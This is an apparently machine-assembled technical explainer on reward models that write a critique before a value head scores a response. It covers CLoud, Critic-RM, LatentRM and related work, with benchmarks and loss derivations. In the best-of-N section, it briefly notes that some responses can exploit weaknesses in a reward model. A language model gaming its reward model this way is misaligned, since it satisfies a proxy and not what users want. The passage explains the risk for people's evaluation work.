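# Reward models that write a critique before giving a scalar score

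## Reward models, value heads and the idea of critiquing first

A reward model scores responses to prompts, giving higher scores to the responses that people would prefer. Developers mainly use it to train chatbots and other language models. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect judgements about answers, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook chapter *Reward Modeling*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards, except that in RLHF developers have to learn the rewards from data. Errors in the scores can spread to the language model because it trains towards whatever the scores favour. Developers also use reward models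 to filter training data and to pick the best of several responses.

The training data are preference pairs, each with one prompt, two responses, and a label marking one response as preferred ("chosen" in most papers) and the other as rejected. The labels come from human annotators or a stronger language model. Human labels are noisy because annotators disagree with one another, and *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the resulting ceiling on accuracy for older human-labelled test sets at between 60 and 70%.

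### How a language model becomes a scorer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each token. When the model writes, an output layer called the language-modelling head converts the latest hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. A reward model needs to output a single score instead, so developers attach a value head (some papers call it a reward head), a small output layer that converts the hidden state at the last token into that score. In the simplest case, it multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. The hidden state at the last token depends on every token before it, so it can carry information about the whole prompt and response. The value head starts with random weights, the network beneath it starts from a pretrained language model, and training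 usually changes both.

The standard loss for this training comes from a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each response a hidden strength p, always positive, and let the chance that response 1 wins be its share of the total strength:

P(1 preferred to 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

A value head can return any number, negative ones included, so the next step is to write each strength as p = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) then gives

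P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability; it gives one half at zero. Training looks for the weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is awkward, so developers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign to get something to minimise. With response 1 as the preferred one, the Bradley-Terry loss for a single pair is

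loss = −log sigmoid(r₁ − r₂)

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and a half-trained reward model scores the preferred response, "Canberra", 1.4 and the rejected one, "Sydney", 0.2. The difference is 1.2, so the probability P of the correct label is sigmoid(1.2), or about 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the difference is still 1.2. If the original scores were swapped, the difference would be −1.2, P would be 0.23 and the loss would be 1.46. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is −(1 − P), which is −0.23 for the correct order and −0.77 for the wrong one, so its magnitude is more than three times as large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

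The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. A score of 1.4 therefore has no meaning by itself, and nothing in the loss makes it comparable to a score of 0.9 on another prompt.

### Plain scalar, hybrid and written-score models

The plain scalar reward model described so far runs the prompt and response through the network's layers once, in a forward pass, and then outputs a score. A one-word answer and a long proof with a slip in the middle both pass through the same number of layers. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) argued that such a model has to do all its reasoning about a response implicitly, within that single pass, while the underlying model's language-modelling head goes unused. They hypothesised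 that this limits accuracy, by analogy with chain-of-thought prompting, in which language models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

In the earlier "LLM-as-a-judge" approach, researchers simply asked a language model to assess a response in words and then state a verdict. Ankner and colleagues observed, however, that such judges generally did worse than plain scalar models at picking the preferred response. The hybrid reward model tries to combine the judge's written reasoning with the scalar model's trained value head. It first writes a critique of the response's strengths and faults, and the value head then scores the prompt, response and critique together. Each token of the critique involves another pass through the network, and later passes can use the text that earlier ones produced. The two main systems of this kind are CLoud (Critique-out-Loud), from Ankner and colleagues,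 and Critic-RM.

The opening diagram of the CLoud paper shows the sequence with a toy example. A user asks how to improve reward models, and the response recommends better preference data and better preference models. The critique is that these suggestions are correct but the response doesn't mention critiques. The value head then outputs a score of 0.379.

A written-score reward model has no value head and gives its judgement in text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, DeepSeek-GRM, which writes a critique containing a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each response. A program then extracts the scores. Other written-score models take two responses and name the better one.

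| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What training adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | Prompt and response | One number from the value head | The network and value head, with the Bradley-Terry loss |
| Hybrid | Prompt and response; then the critique as well | A critique, then one number from the value head | The network and language-modelling head, to write critiques; the network and value head, with the Bradley-Terry loss |
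| Written-score | Prompt and one or more responses | Text that contains a score or verdict | The network and language-modelling head, on examples of judgements or by reinforcement learning; some judges get only a prompt and no special training |

A value head returns a number on a continuous scale, whereas a ten-point written scale often produces ties. A plain scalar model also returns the same score each time it scores the same response, as *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out, so running it again gains nothing. A hybrid model can write a different critique on each run, and its score can change with the critique. However, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a written judgement takes hundreds of tokens and orders of magnitude more computation than a scalar model's single step. A hybrid model also has to write text, so it loses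 much of the scalar model's speed.

Terminology varies across the field. Liu and colleagues call the hybrid design "semi-scalar", as does Wu (2025) in the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, which describes it as a model with two heads. Wu, Zhang and colleagues use "hybrid" for a different design, in which no value head scores a critique. Their model gives a quick verdict with its first token and writes out its reasoning only when its confidence is low.

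### How researchers test reward models

The most common test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. A correctly ranked pair counts the same whether the gap between the two scores is small or large.

Best-of-N is closer to how people use reward models. A language model produces N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the top scorer becomes the answer. One bad response with an inflated score is enough to spoil the choice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that a larger N makes it more likely both that a correct answer is among the samples and that some response exploits a weakness in the reward model. Accuracy can be much lower on best-of-N than on pairs. On the helpfulness tests in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues,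 2024), GPT-4o picked the better response in 81.5% of pairs but ranked the best response above every listed rival only 63.9% of the time.

Four benchmarks recur in the work on hybrid models.

RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 test pairs in four categories. Chat (358 pairs) covers ordinary conversation with fairly clear winners. Chat Hard (456) has trick questions and responses that look good but answer a subtly different instruction. Safety (740) tests whether a model prefers refusals of dangerous requests but not of harmless ones that merely contain alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct mathematics and code with faulty versions. The original overall score also included older preference test sets at half weight. Ankner and colleagues average only the four categories, which changes scores slightly. ArmoRM, the leading open model in the original paper, scored 89.0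 with the older sets and averages 90.8 without them.

PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. One contains 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The other contains 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a program can mark as right or wrong.

RMB, from Zhou and colleagues, covers 49 kinds of real-world request, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness, and includes both pairwise and best-of-N tests. Its labels are based on GPT-4's ratings, which agreed with human annotators on about three-quarters of a sample of 200 pairs.

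ArenaHard tests the responses a reward model chooses, not its scores. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries. A judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline. Ankner and colleagues use ArenaHard to evaluate best-of-N selection, with up to 16 responses per prompt.

RewardBench is no longer a hard test, so its results from 2024 are out of date. By March 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues listed a plain scalar model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, at 95.1% on it, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. Frick and colleagues had earlier trained language models with several different reward models and asked human voters to judge the results. Among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. Researchers still use the benchmark,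 and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports scores on it.

The direct successor to RewardBench is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing yields 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally good answers and checks whether the model ranks all of them above the wrong ones. About 70% of the prompts are real user queries that no earlier benchmark had used. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original; INF-ORM drops from 95.1 to 76.5. Wang, He and colleagues (September 2026) test on RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB and two further sets: RM-Bench, which checks whether a model scores substance above polish, and JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with objectively correct answers. RM-Bench is nearly saturated, since *Patterning in Practice*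 (2026) lists a plain scalar model at 96.0. *RubricBench* (2026) argues that RewardBench 2, PPE and RMB also rely on outdated or trivial prompts.

An old benchmark like RewardBench can still help show whether writing critiques improves a reward model. If two models share a base model and training data, and only one writes critiques, the difference between their scores is informative even if both scores are low by today's standards. Comparisons between unrelated models are much less useful. When Malik and colleagues published their results, the top entry was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a plain scalar model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far more general model that gave written judgments, scored 79.5. This shows that a scalar model can outscore a more general model without writing critiques, but not whether the same scalar model would have done better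 with them.

### Two questions about the critique

The hybrid design's intuitive appeal does not show that the critique improves the score. The model writes the critique from the same prompt and response that a plain scalar model receives, so the critique adds no new evidence about the response. It can, however, give the model more computation and let it use what it learned from the critiques in its training data.

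The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the scores of the two responses, with no term for whether the critique is true. The value head takes a hidden state that depends on both the response and the critique, so a model could in principle write a mistaken critique and still rank the responses correctly. It could also describe the real fault accurately and then give the faulty response the higher score.

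## How the model learns to write critiques

Preference pairs normally come without critiques, so developers of a hybrid model need another source of example critiques. CLoud learns from critiques written by a much larger model, while Critic-RM learns from filtered critiques written by the same model that will become the reward model.

### CLoud: imitating a teacher

Ankner and colleagues took their prompts from two public collections, UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, which together cover chat, instruction following and reasoning. They cut UltraInteract, which is almost twice as large, to the size of UltraFeedback. They discarded the responses that came with the prompts and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, write two new ones for each prompt. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which is about fifty times larger, then labelled one of the two as preferred, so CLoud learns the large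 model's preferences rather than those of human annotators.

The 405B model also wrote a teacher critique of each response. It was told to assess whether the response was helpful, relevant and concise, and to identify any important missing information. The critique didn't need to be polite and couldn't include a numerical score, so the value head can't simply copy a grade from the text. The model was given each response without the other one or the label, so its critiques may not agree with its earlier verdict. It could be harsher on the response it had preferred, and CLoud's procedure doesn't check for this.

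The reward model then learns to imitate the teacher critiques through supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary next-token training on example texts. For a prompt x, a response y and a teacher critique with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss is

critique loss = −Σₜ log p(cₜ | x, y, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁)

Each term in the loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt, the response and the critique so far. Ankner and colleagues add up the losses for the two critiques in a pair. The fine-tuned model then writes its own critiques of the training responses, and the value head learns from those instead of the teacher's.

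### Critic-RM: filtering the model's own critiques

A stronger teacher costs money to run, and the developers of the strongest models don't have one. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, designed Critic-RM to work without one. They started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model that can write a passable critique when prompted. They took most of their preference pairs from public datasets with human labels. For mathematics, they made their own pairs from problems with known answers, marking correct solutions as preferred and incorrect ones as rejected.

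The 70B model writes 10 critiques of every response, each with a score from 1 to 10. It samples the critiques at a temperature of 0.9, which makes them vary. Yu and colleagues use the scores only to filter the response pairs. They keep a pair only if the preferred response has the higher average score.

In a hypothetical preference pair, the prompt asks how long a journey lasts if the train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. The preferred response gives the correct answer, 1 hour 35 minutes, and the rejected response gives 1 hour 25 minutes.

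| Response | Scores from ten critiques | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour 35 minutes (preferred) | 9, 8, 9, 4, 8, 9, 7, 9, 8, 9 | 8.0 |
| 1 hour 25 minutes (rejected) | 3, 8, 4, 7, 3, 8, 4, 3, 8, 4 | 5.2 |

The pair passes because 8.0 is higher than 5.2. But four critiques approved of the wrong answer and one marked down the right answer, and all five stay in the data because the filter keeps or drops whole pairs. If the means had been 6.1 and 6.4, the filter would have dropped the pair, and the value head would also have lost it as a training example. A pair can fail because the human label is wrong or because the 70B model misjudged a difficult case. The mean scores can't distinguish these two causes, so the filter probably removes some hard but correctly labelled pairs along with the mislabelled ones.

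Yu and colleagues tried two ways of dealing with the bad critiques in the surviving pairs. In the summarising version, the 70B model reads all ten critiques of a response and writes a new one, which should keep the points most of them share and leave out isolated mistakes. They produce more summaries by shuffling the ten critiques and repeating the step. In the train example, the six critiques that gave the wrong answer a low score would probably mention the arithmetic slip, so the summary probably would too.

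In the ranking version, the model grades each critique from 1 to 10 without seeing the preference label, and only the top two are kept. A fluent defence of "1 hour 25 minutes" can therefore become a training target if the model grades it highly. Summarising works when most of the critiques are right. Ranking can also work when most are bad, but only if the model can recognise a good one.

Yu and colleagues derive their critique loss by treating the critique as a hidden step between the response and the preference. The probability that one response wins is then a sum over every critique the model might write, which is impossible to compute. They use Jensen's inequality to replace the sum with a bound that has two parts, the Bradley-Terry loss with critiques included and a KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the model's critiques is from that of ideal ones.

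The ideal distribution is unknown, so they approximate it by giving equal probability to each of the K critiques that survived. They also swap the direction of the divergence, because the original direction can make the model's output collapse onto a few texts. For each response, this leaves

critique loss = −(1/K) Σ log q(z | x, y)

where q(z | x, y) is the probability that the model gives to a whole critique z, and the sum runs over the K critiques. With one critique per response, this is the same as CLoud's loss. Both systems learn by imitation and differ in which texts they imitate. Critic-RM spends the first of its two passes through the data on critiques alone and brings in the value head's loss during the second.

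Generating critiques without a teacher does not obviously save computation. Critic-RM needs 20 critiques per pair, plus the summaries or grades, from a model about a sixth of the size of CLoud's teacher. CLoud needs only two teacher critiques per pair and one comparison. The better argument for self-generated critiques is that they remain available when no stronger model exists. However, the model must already critique reasonably well, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and they tested only one model. Filtering also can only select from critiques the smaller model was able to write, while a teacher can point out errors that model would never have found.

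### One response at a time

CLoud and Critic-RM critique each response separately because the value head has to score single responses. If a critique discussed two responses, each response's score would depend on the other response. Best-of-16 selection requires 16 critiques this way, while critiquing every pair would require 120. During reinforcement learning, there may be only one response to score.

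The model critiques each response separately, so it can't compare them directly. It might describe two essays as clear but slightly long, and miss a difference that would be obvious side by side. LLM judges are often given both responses together, which avoids this problem.

Writing separate critiques is also slow. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) counts 2N passes to critique and score N responses, twice as many as scoring alone. That count treats writing a whole critique as one pass, so the actual number is higher. The paper's own model joins all N responses into one input and scores each one in a single pass, without writing critiques.

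A value head can also score several responses after a joint critique. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hybrid called LatentRM. LatentRM has two networks that start as copies of the same model, one to write the critique and one to score the responses. The writing network sees all the candidate responses, sets out criteria for the task, assesses each response against them and writes a score from 0 to 10 for each. Its prompt encourages comparisons between responses. The scoring network reads the whole text, and its value head converts the hidden state just before each written score into a number. Each response gets its own score, but that score can change if the other candidates do.

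Developers must also decide whether to use the same critique prompt for every task. CLoud's teacher has one general prompt, while Critic-RM has separate prompts for chat, mathematics, code and safety. The mathematics prompt instructs the model to solve the problem itself before looking for errors, and the code prompt includes checks of syntax, logic and return values. Under the safety prompt, the model must consider whether the request is harmful and treat refusing a harmless request as a fault. Using separate prompts means choosing the right one for each task, which Yu and colleagues did by dataset on benchmarks. Critic-RM's separate prompts could explain part of any advantage over CLoud. LatentRM uses a single prompt but has the model identify the kind of task and rank suitable criteria by importance.

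### Critiques that would fit any response

A common failure is the generic critique, in which the model writes that a response is clear but could be more detailed, without identifying its actual flaws. Yu and colleagues give two examples from a version of CLoud that they retrained on their own data.

In the first, the prompt asks about a difficult decision the writer had to make. The rejected response is about fixing a software bug, which answers a different question. CLoud's critique describes it as a clear and specific example that could be more concise, and criticizes the preferred response for unnecessary details and a lack of depth. The value head then gives the rejected response 0.66 and the preferred one 0.46, which is the wrong order. Critic-RM's critique notes that the rejected response describes solving a problem instead of making a decision, and Critic-RM gives the rejected response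 0.07 and the preferred one 0.97.

The second prompt is about why self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, is useful for language processing. The rejected response explains the method in general and barely mentions language. CLoud's critiques describe both responses as "generally helpful", and it again scores the rejected response higher, at 0.27 to 0.17. Critic-RM's critique points out the missing connection to language processing, and Critic-RM ranks the responses correctly.

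Yu and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate Critic-RM's advantage, so they don't show how often either system fails. Critic-RM's critiques also have faults. In the first example, one objection to the rejected response is that its story is fictional, but the preferred response is also fictional. In the second, the preferred response defines catastrophic forgetting as difficulty generalising from small datasets, when the term means losing old abilities while learning new ones. Neither Critic-RM's critique nor CLoud's mentions the mistake, and Critic-RM's calls the response accurate.

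A randomly chosen example in the CLoud paper has the same weakness. The problem is to find the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The preferred response correctly answers −2, and the rejected one answers −1. The 8B CLoud model's critiques describe both responses as "generally helpful" and fault both for assuming the user knows the quadratic formula. The critique of the rejected response recommends checking the solution but doesn't include the check, and even describes −1 as valid. Substituting −1 gives 2/(−1) − 1 = −3, not −1, so the answer is wrong. The value head still ranks the pair correctly, at 0.0027 against −0.0149, even though the critique missed the error.

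The teacher's prompt may partly explain why CLoud's critiques so often contain complaints about missing information. The teacher is prompted to assess every response for helpfulness, relevance, concision and missing information, and CLoud's critiques follow that list closely. Almost any answer could include more, so checking for missing information nearly always produces a complaint.

The critique loss could also contribute, because it counts every token equally. Suppose a teacher critique has 200 tokens and only one, the word "incorrect", states the verdict. A half-trained model gives that word a probability of 0.1 and each of the other 199 tokens a probability of 0.6. The total loss is about 104, and the verdict accounts for 2.3 of it. Raising the verdict's probability to 0.9 would reduce the loss by 2.2, while raising the others from 0.60 to 0.62 would reduce it by 6.5. A model can therefore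 reduce this loss substantially by learning how critiques usually sound, even if it often gets the verdict wrong.

### Training on what a critique achieves

Later systems have looked for better critiques to imitate, or have stopped relying on imitation. *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to critique and score answers about images and video, using critiques based on human notes. More than 50 annotators spent two months ranking responses and writing down their reasons. Their notes were accurate but too short to be good training targets, so GPT-4o expanded them under strict instructions not to add new claims. The critique loss is the same as CLoud's. *BaseReward* (2025) trained a model of this type on reasoning generated by GPT-4o, and warns that a poorly trained critic can become a bottleneck for the whole reward model.

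Another approach is to test whether a critique helps fix the response. *MMC* (2025) describes a critic for questions about images, with both a language-modelling head and a score head. For each wrong answer in the training data, a second model receives the question, the answer and a critique, and tries ten revisions. The critique stays in the training set only if at least three revisions are correct. This should remove many generic complaints, but the second model might have got three right just by trying again. The test also doesn't cover critiques of answers that were already right.

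Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic to write critiques that lead to successful revisions. The critic reviews computer programs and has no value head. In the first stage, they ran each program on a set of tests, had the model write critiques with the results as hints, and then trained it to write these critiques without the hints. In the second stage, the model wrote new critiques, and they rewarded it whenever a revised program passed every test.

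On CodeContests, a benchmark of competition problems, the original model solved 7.88% of problems without critiques and 8.36% after critiquing its own work. Training it to imitate the hinted critiques left that rate unchanged, and reinforcement learning raised it to 11.76%. The critic's F1 score for judging whether programs were correct, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 with imitation and only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning. Imitation taught the critic to judge code but not to give advice that led to working fixes. A reward model mainly needs judgement, so imitation may suit it better than the revision results suggest. However, the hinted critiques were written using real test results, which CLoud's teacher didn't have.

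LatentRM applies reinforcement learning to the hybrid design. Lee and colleagues object that a fixed set of critiques goes out of date as the model changes during training, and that nobody knows whether imitating them helps the value head. They train the critique writer without example critiques. It writes eight critiques for each prompt, and each critique's reward is the log-probability that the scoring network assigns to the correct ranking when given that critique. With two responses, the reward is log sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the preferred response's score and r₂ is the other's. This is the negative of the Bradley-Terry loss.

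Suppose three critiques of the same pair lead to score differences of 2, 0.5 and −1 in favour of the preferred response. Their rewards are −0.13, −0.47 and −1.31, with a mean of −0.64. Training subtracts the mean, which leaves +0.51, +0.16 and −0.67. The writer becomes more likely to produce critiques like the first two and less likely to produce ones like the third. The scoring network learns from the same critiques at the same time. As with the Bradley-Terry loss, a false critique can still get a high reward if it raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

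Lee and colleagues compared this with a version that rewarded the writer when the scores it wrote put the responses in the right order. LatentRM reached 82.8% on RM-Bench, against 81.7% for that version, and 72.1% against 71.9% on the part of PPE with checkable answers. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller gap could easily be chance.

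## How the value head scores a response with its critique

### From critique to score

A hybrid model's score for a prompt x, a response y and a critique c is r(x, y, c). The value head computes it from the hidden state at the end of the critique, whereas a plain scalar model uses the hidden state at the end of the response.

In CLoud, the language-modelling head and the value head share a single network. By the time the network finishes the critique, it has already processed the prompt and response, so scoring takes almost no extra computation. In Critic-RM, Yu and colleagues put a special token after the critique and take the score from that token's hidden state. *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does much the same in DeScore, a hybrid that judges AI-generated videos.

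Training, rather than the architecture, determines how much the score depends on the response and how much on the critique. This balance depends in particular on the critiques used to train the value head.

Ankner and colleagues include a randomly chosen example from RewardBench's Chat category. A user who has started playing *Into the Breach*, a turn-based strategy game, asks what "perfect information" means. The preferred response explains that the game hides nothing that could affect the player's decisions, and contrasts this with games where enemy units can be hidden. The rejected response defines perfect information as everyone having the same information at the same time. This definition is looser, because two players can share the same incomplete view. The response also discusses fairness and what makes the game unusual.

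The 8B CLoud model's two critiques are hard to tell apart at first. Both call the response a "clear and concise explanation", both accept its definition as accurate, and both want more about how the game achieves perfect information. The critique of the rejected response also complains that two of its three paragraphs wander from the question. The value head gives the preferred response 0.0170 and the rejected one −0.0215, so

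difference = 0.0170 − (−0.0215) = 0.0385

P(preferred response wins) = sigmoid(0.0385) ≈ 0.51

RewardBench counts this as a correct answer, although a model that couldn't tell the responses apart would give 50%. The 70B model's scores for the same pair, 0.0352 and −0.0153, also give a probability of about 51%.

Read as probabilities, these margins give nearly even odds for both models. But CLoud ranks well over nine in ten of the Chat pairs correctly, so if margins like these are typical, the probabilities greatly understate its accuracy. The margins are even smaller in the paper's other random example, the algebra problem with the answer −2, at 0.0176 for the 8B model and 0.0147 for the 70B one. Lighter training may be part of the reason, since the 8B CLoud model did best with one pass through the data, while the plain scalar model did best with two passes at five times the learning rate.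 Pairwise accuracy and best-of-N depend only on the order of the scores, so neither test would reveal the problem.

### One network, two losses

Once the model has learned to imitate the teacher critiques, Ankner and colleagues attach a new value head and train the whole model on a joint loss:

joint loss = preference loss + λ × critique loss

preference loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻))

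Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques. The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with critiques added to the input. The critique loss is the same next-token loss as before, but its targets are now critiques the model itself wrote at the end of the imitation stage. Ankner and colleagues tried 0.75, 1 and 1.25 for λ, the weight of the critique loss, and found that 1.25 worked best for the 8B model and 0.75 for the 70B model.

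Ankner and colleagues keep the critique loss, which trains the model to imitate its own critiques, so that it doesn't lose its ability to write them or overfit to producing scores. Both heads depend on the same network, and the preference loss alone would change the hidden states to suit the value head, even if the critiques got worse.

The mathematics shows how the critique loss prevents this. Call the model at the end of the imitation stage p̃ and the model during joint training p. If the critiques are plain samples from p̃, then on average

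critique loss = entropy of p̃ + KL(p̃ ‖ p)

The entropy is constant, so only the KL divergence matters. At the start of joint training, p and p̃ are identical, so the divergence and the expected gradient of the critique loss are both zero. Only after the preference loss has changed the model's writing does the critique loss, on average, move p back towards p̃. At this stage, the critique loss therefore keeps the critiques from getting worse but doesn't improve them.

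Ankner and colleagues' sweep didn't include λ = 0, so it doesn't show how much damage the preference loss would do alone. In a closely related experiment, *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) trained a language model to judge a response by writing out its reasoning and then giving a score from 1 to 5. When training continued with only the loss on the score, the judge had trouble stopping, sometimes wrote at great length, and often never reached the phrase that was supposed to introduce the score. This judge has no value head, but it has the same conflict between writing and scoring in one network.

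### Teacher critiques or the model's own

Ankner and colleagues train the value head on the model's own critiques, even though the teacher's are presumably better than those an 8B model writes. They do this because the finished model is used without the teacher, so the value head has to score responses using critiques the model wrote itself.

Running the joint training on the teacher critiques instead of the model's own lowered average accuracy on RewardBench by 5.60 points for the 8B model and 3.03 points for the 70B model. With best-of-16 selection on ArenaHard, the win rate fell by 3.31 points for the 8B model and 1.56 points for the 70B model. The only RewardBench category score that didn't fall was the 70B model's on Chat Hard.

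At 8B, CLoud beats the plain scalar model by 4.65 points on RewardBench, but training on teacher critiques loses more than that. By subtraction, an 8B hybrid trained on teacher critiques would score about a point below the plain scalar model, while a 70B hybrid would keep roughly half its advantage. On best-of-16, the loss exceeds the gain at both sizes.

The experiment changes two things at once. The value head trains on the teacher's critiques, and the critique loss keeps training the model to imitate the teacher. The second change should be harmless or even helpful to the model's critique writing, so the value head is the more likely source of the problem. Ankner and colleagues also describe tuning the training settings only for the plain and standard CLoud models, and the teacher-critique version may have needed different ones.

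A simplified calculation shows how better critiques in training can produce a worse scorer. Suppose the value head predicts which response is preferred from two independent signals: the critiques' verdicts and its own assessment of the responses, which is right 75% of the time. The best weight for a signal is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, so the weight for the value head's own assessment should be ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

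| Training critiques | How often they are right in training | Weight the value head learns | Clue that wins a disagreement | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | 95% | 2.94 | Critique | 70% |
| Model's own | 70% | 0.85 | Reading of the responses | 75% |

In use, both versions get the model's own critiques, which are right 70% of the time. The value head trained on teacher critiques trusts them far too much and does worse than it would have done by ignoring them. (With just two yes-or-no clues, the stronger always wins, so here the critique never helps the other version either. With clues of varying strength it could.)

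Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern in their judge. Their training set has about 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 wrote both the reasoning and the score. They first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on GPT-4's reasoning. Then they had that model write its own reasoning for every example, discarded the scores it gave, and trained a fresh copy of Mistral on the new reasoning with GPT-4's scores. They measured success by correlation with the reference scores, averaged over four test sets.

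| What the judge trained on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Scores only, no reasoning | 0.623 |
| GPT-4's reasoning and scores | 0.556 |
| Its own reasoning, with GPT-4's scores | 0.650 |

As with the 8B CLoud model, training on a stronger model's text made the judge worse than using no text. The judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning had learned to extract the score from that text. Chiang and colleagues measured this on the judge's own training examples, where its typical error was 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when it had to write its own. For the final judge, both errors were 0.45.

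This probably overstates the danger for CLoud. GPT-4 wrote both the reasoning and the scores in the TRACT data, so the reasoning is likely to reveal the score. CLoud's teacher critiqued each response without seeing the preference label, and its critiques predict that label less reliably.

TRACT had to restart from the original Mistral model to train its final judge, because continuing from the judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning gave a correlation of only 0.515. CLoud does continue from the model that imitated the teacher, but that model has never produced a score, so further training doesn't have to correct poor scoring. In TRACT, training on the judge's own reasoning also helped only with a loss that measures how far off a score is. With ordinary next-token training, which penalizes a prediction of 5 no more than a prediction of 2 when the correct score is 1, it reached a correlation of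 0.521, compared with 0.557 for GPT-4's reasoning. A hybrid's Bradley-Terry loss already depends on the size of the score difference.

Unlike CLoud, MM-RLHF trains its value head on critiques based on human notes, because Zhang and colleagues feared that the model's own critiques would be too noisy early in training. Accuracy on their 170 test pairs was 75% without critiques and 85% with the model's own, so the mismatch between training and test critiques didn't eliminate the benefit, though it may have reduced it. Accuracy rose to 93% when the model received the human critiques at test time as well. Part of that gain must come from the quality of the human notes, since the annotators who wrote them had also ranked the responses. Without a version trained on the model's own critiques, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from removing the mismatch.

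### The critique as a hidden variable

CLoud's joint loss simply adds two sensible objectives together. Yu and colleagues try to derive theirs from a single one, the probability of the preference labels, with the critiques as a hidden step (a latent variable) in between. Leaving out the prompt to save space, that probability is

P(y⁺ wins) = Σ P(y⁺ wins | c⁺, c⁻) × p\*(c⁺ | y⁺) × p\*(c⁻ | y⁻)

The sum covers every possible pair of critiques, and p\* is the distribution of ideal critiques. Suppose that there are only two possibilities. With probability 0.6, the critiques catch the error in the rejected response and the preferred response wins with probability 0.9. Otherwise they miss it and the preferred response wins with probability 0.4. Then

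P(y⁺ wins) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

and the loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36.

With real critiques, computing the full sum is impractical, but a program can sample a few critiques, compute the loss for each and take the average. In the example, the average is 0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.43. This is higher than the true loss of 0.36, and Jensen's inequality guarantees that it can never be lower, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Minimizing the average therefore lowers an upper bound on the true loss.

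The samples have to come from the model's own distribution of critiques, q, since p\* is unknown. Yu and colleagues multiply and divide each term of the sum by q and then apply the inequality, which gives

−log P(y⁺ wins) ≤ average over q of [−log P(y⁺ wins | c⁺, c⁻)] + KL(q⁺ ‖ p\*⁺) + KL(q⁻ ‖ p\*⁻)

where the superscripts mark the critiques of the preferred and rejected responses. The averaged term is the preference loss, and the KL terms penalise critiques unlike the ideal ones. A lower bound on the log-probability of the label is the same thing as this upper bound on the loss.

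Yu and colleagues then replace p\* with the K surviving critiques and switch from KL(q ‖ p\*) to the forward KL, KL(p\* ‖ q). They mention the risk of collapse, but a simpler reason to switch is that KL(q ‖ p\*) would be infinite. It averages log(q/p\*) over everything the model might write, and almost all of that lies outside the K surviving critiques, where p\* is zero. The forward KL averages over only the surviving critiques, so it stays finite, and it equals Critic-RM's critique loss apart from a constant.

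The forward KL also favours varied critiques. With two surviving critiques, a model that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a critique loss of 0.69. If it gives one 0.98 and the other 0.01, the loss is 2.31. With the KL in its original direction, a model could do fairly well by repeating one good critique.

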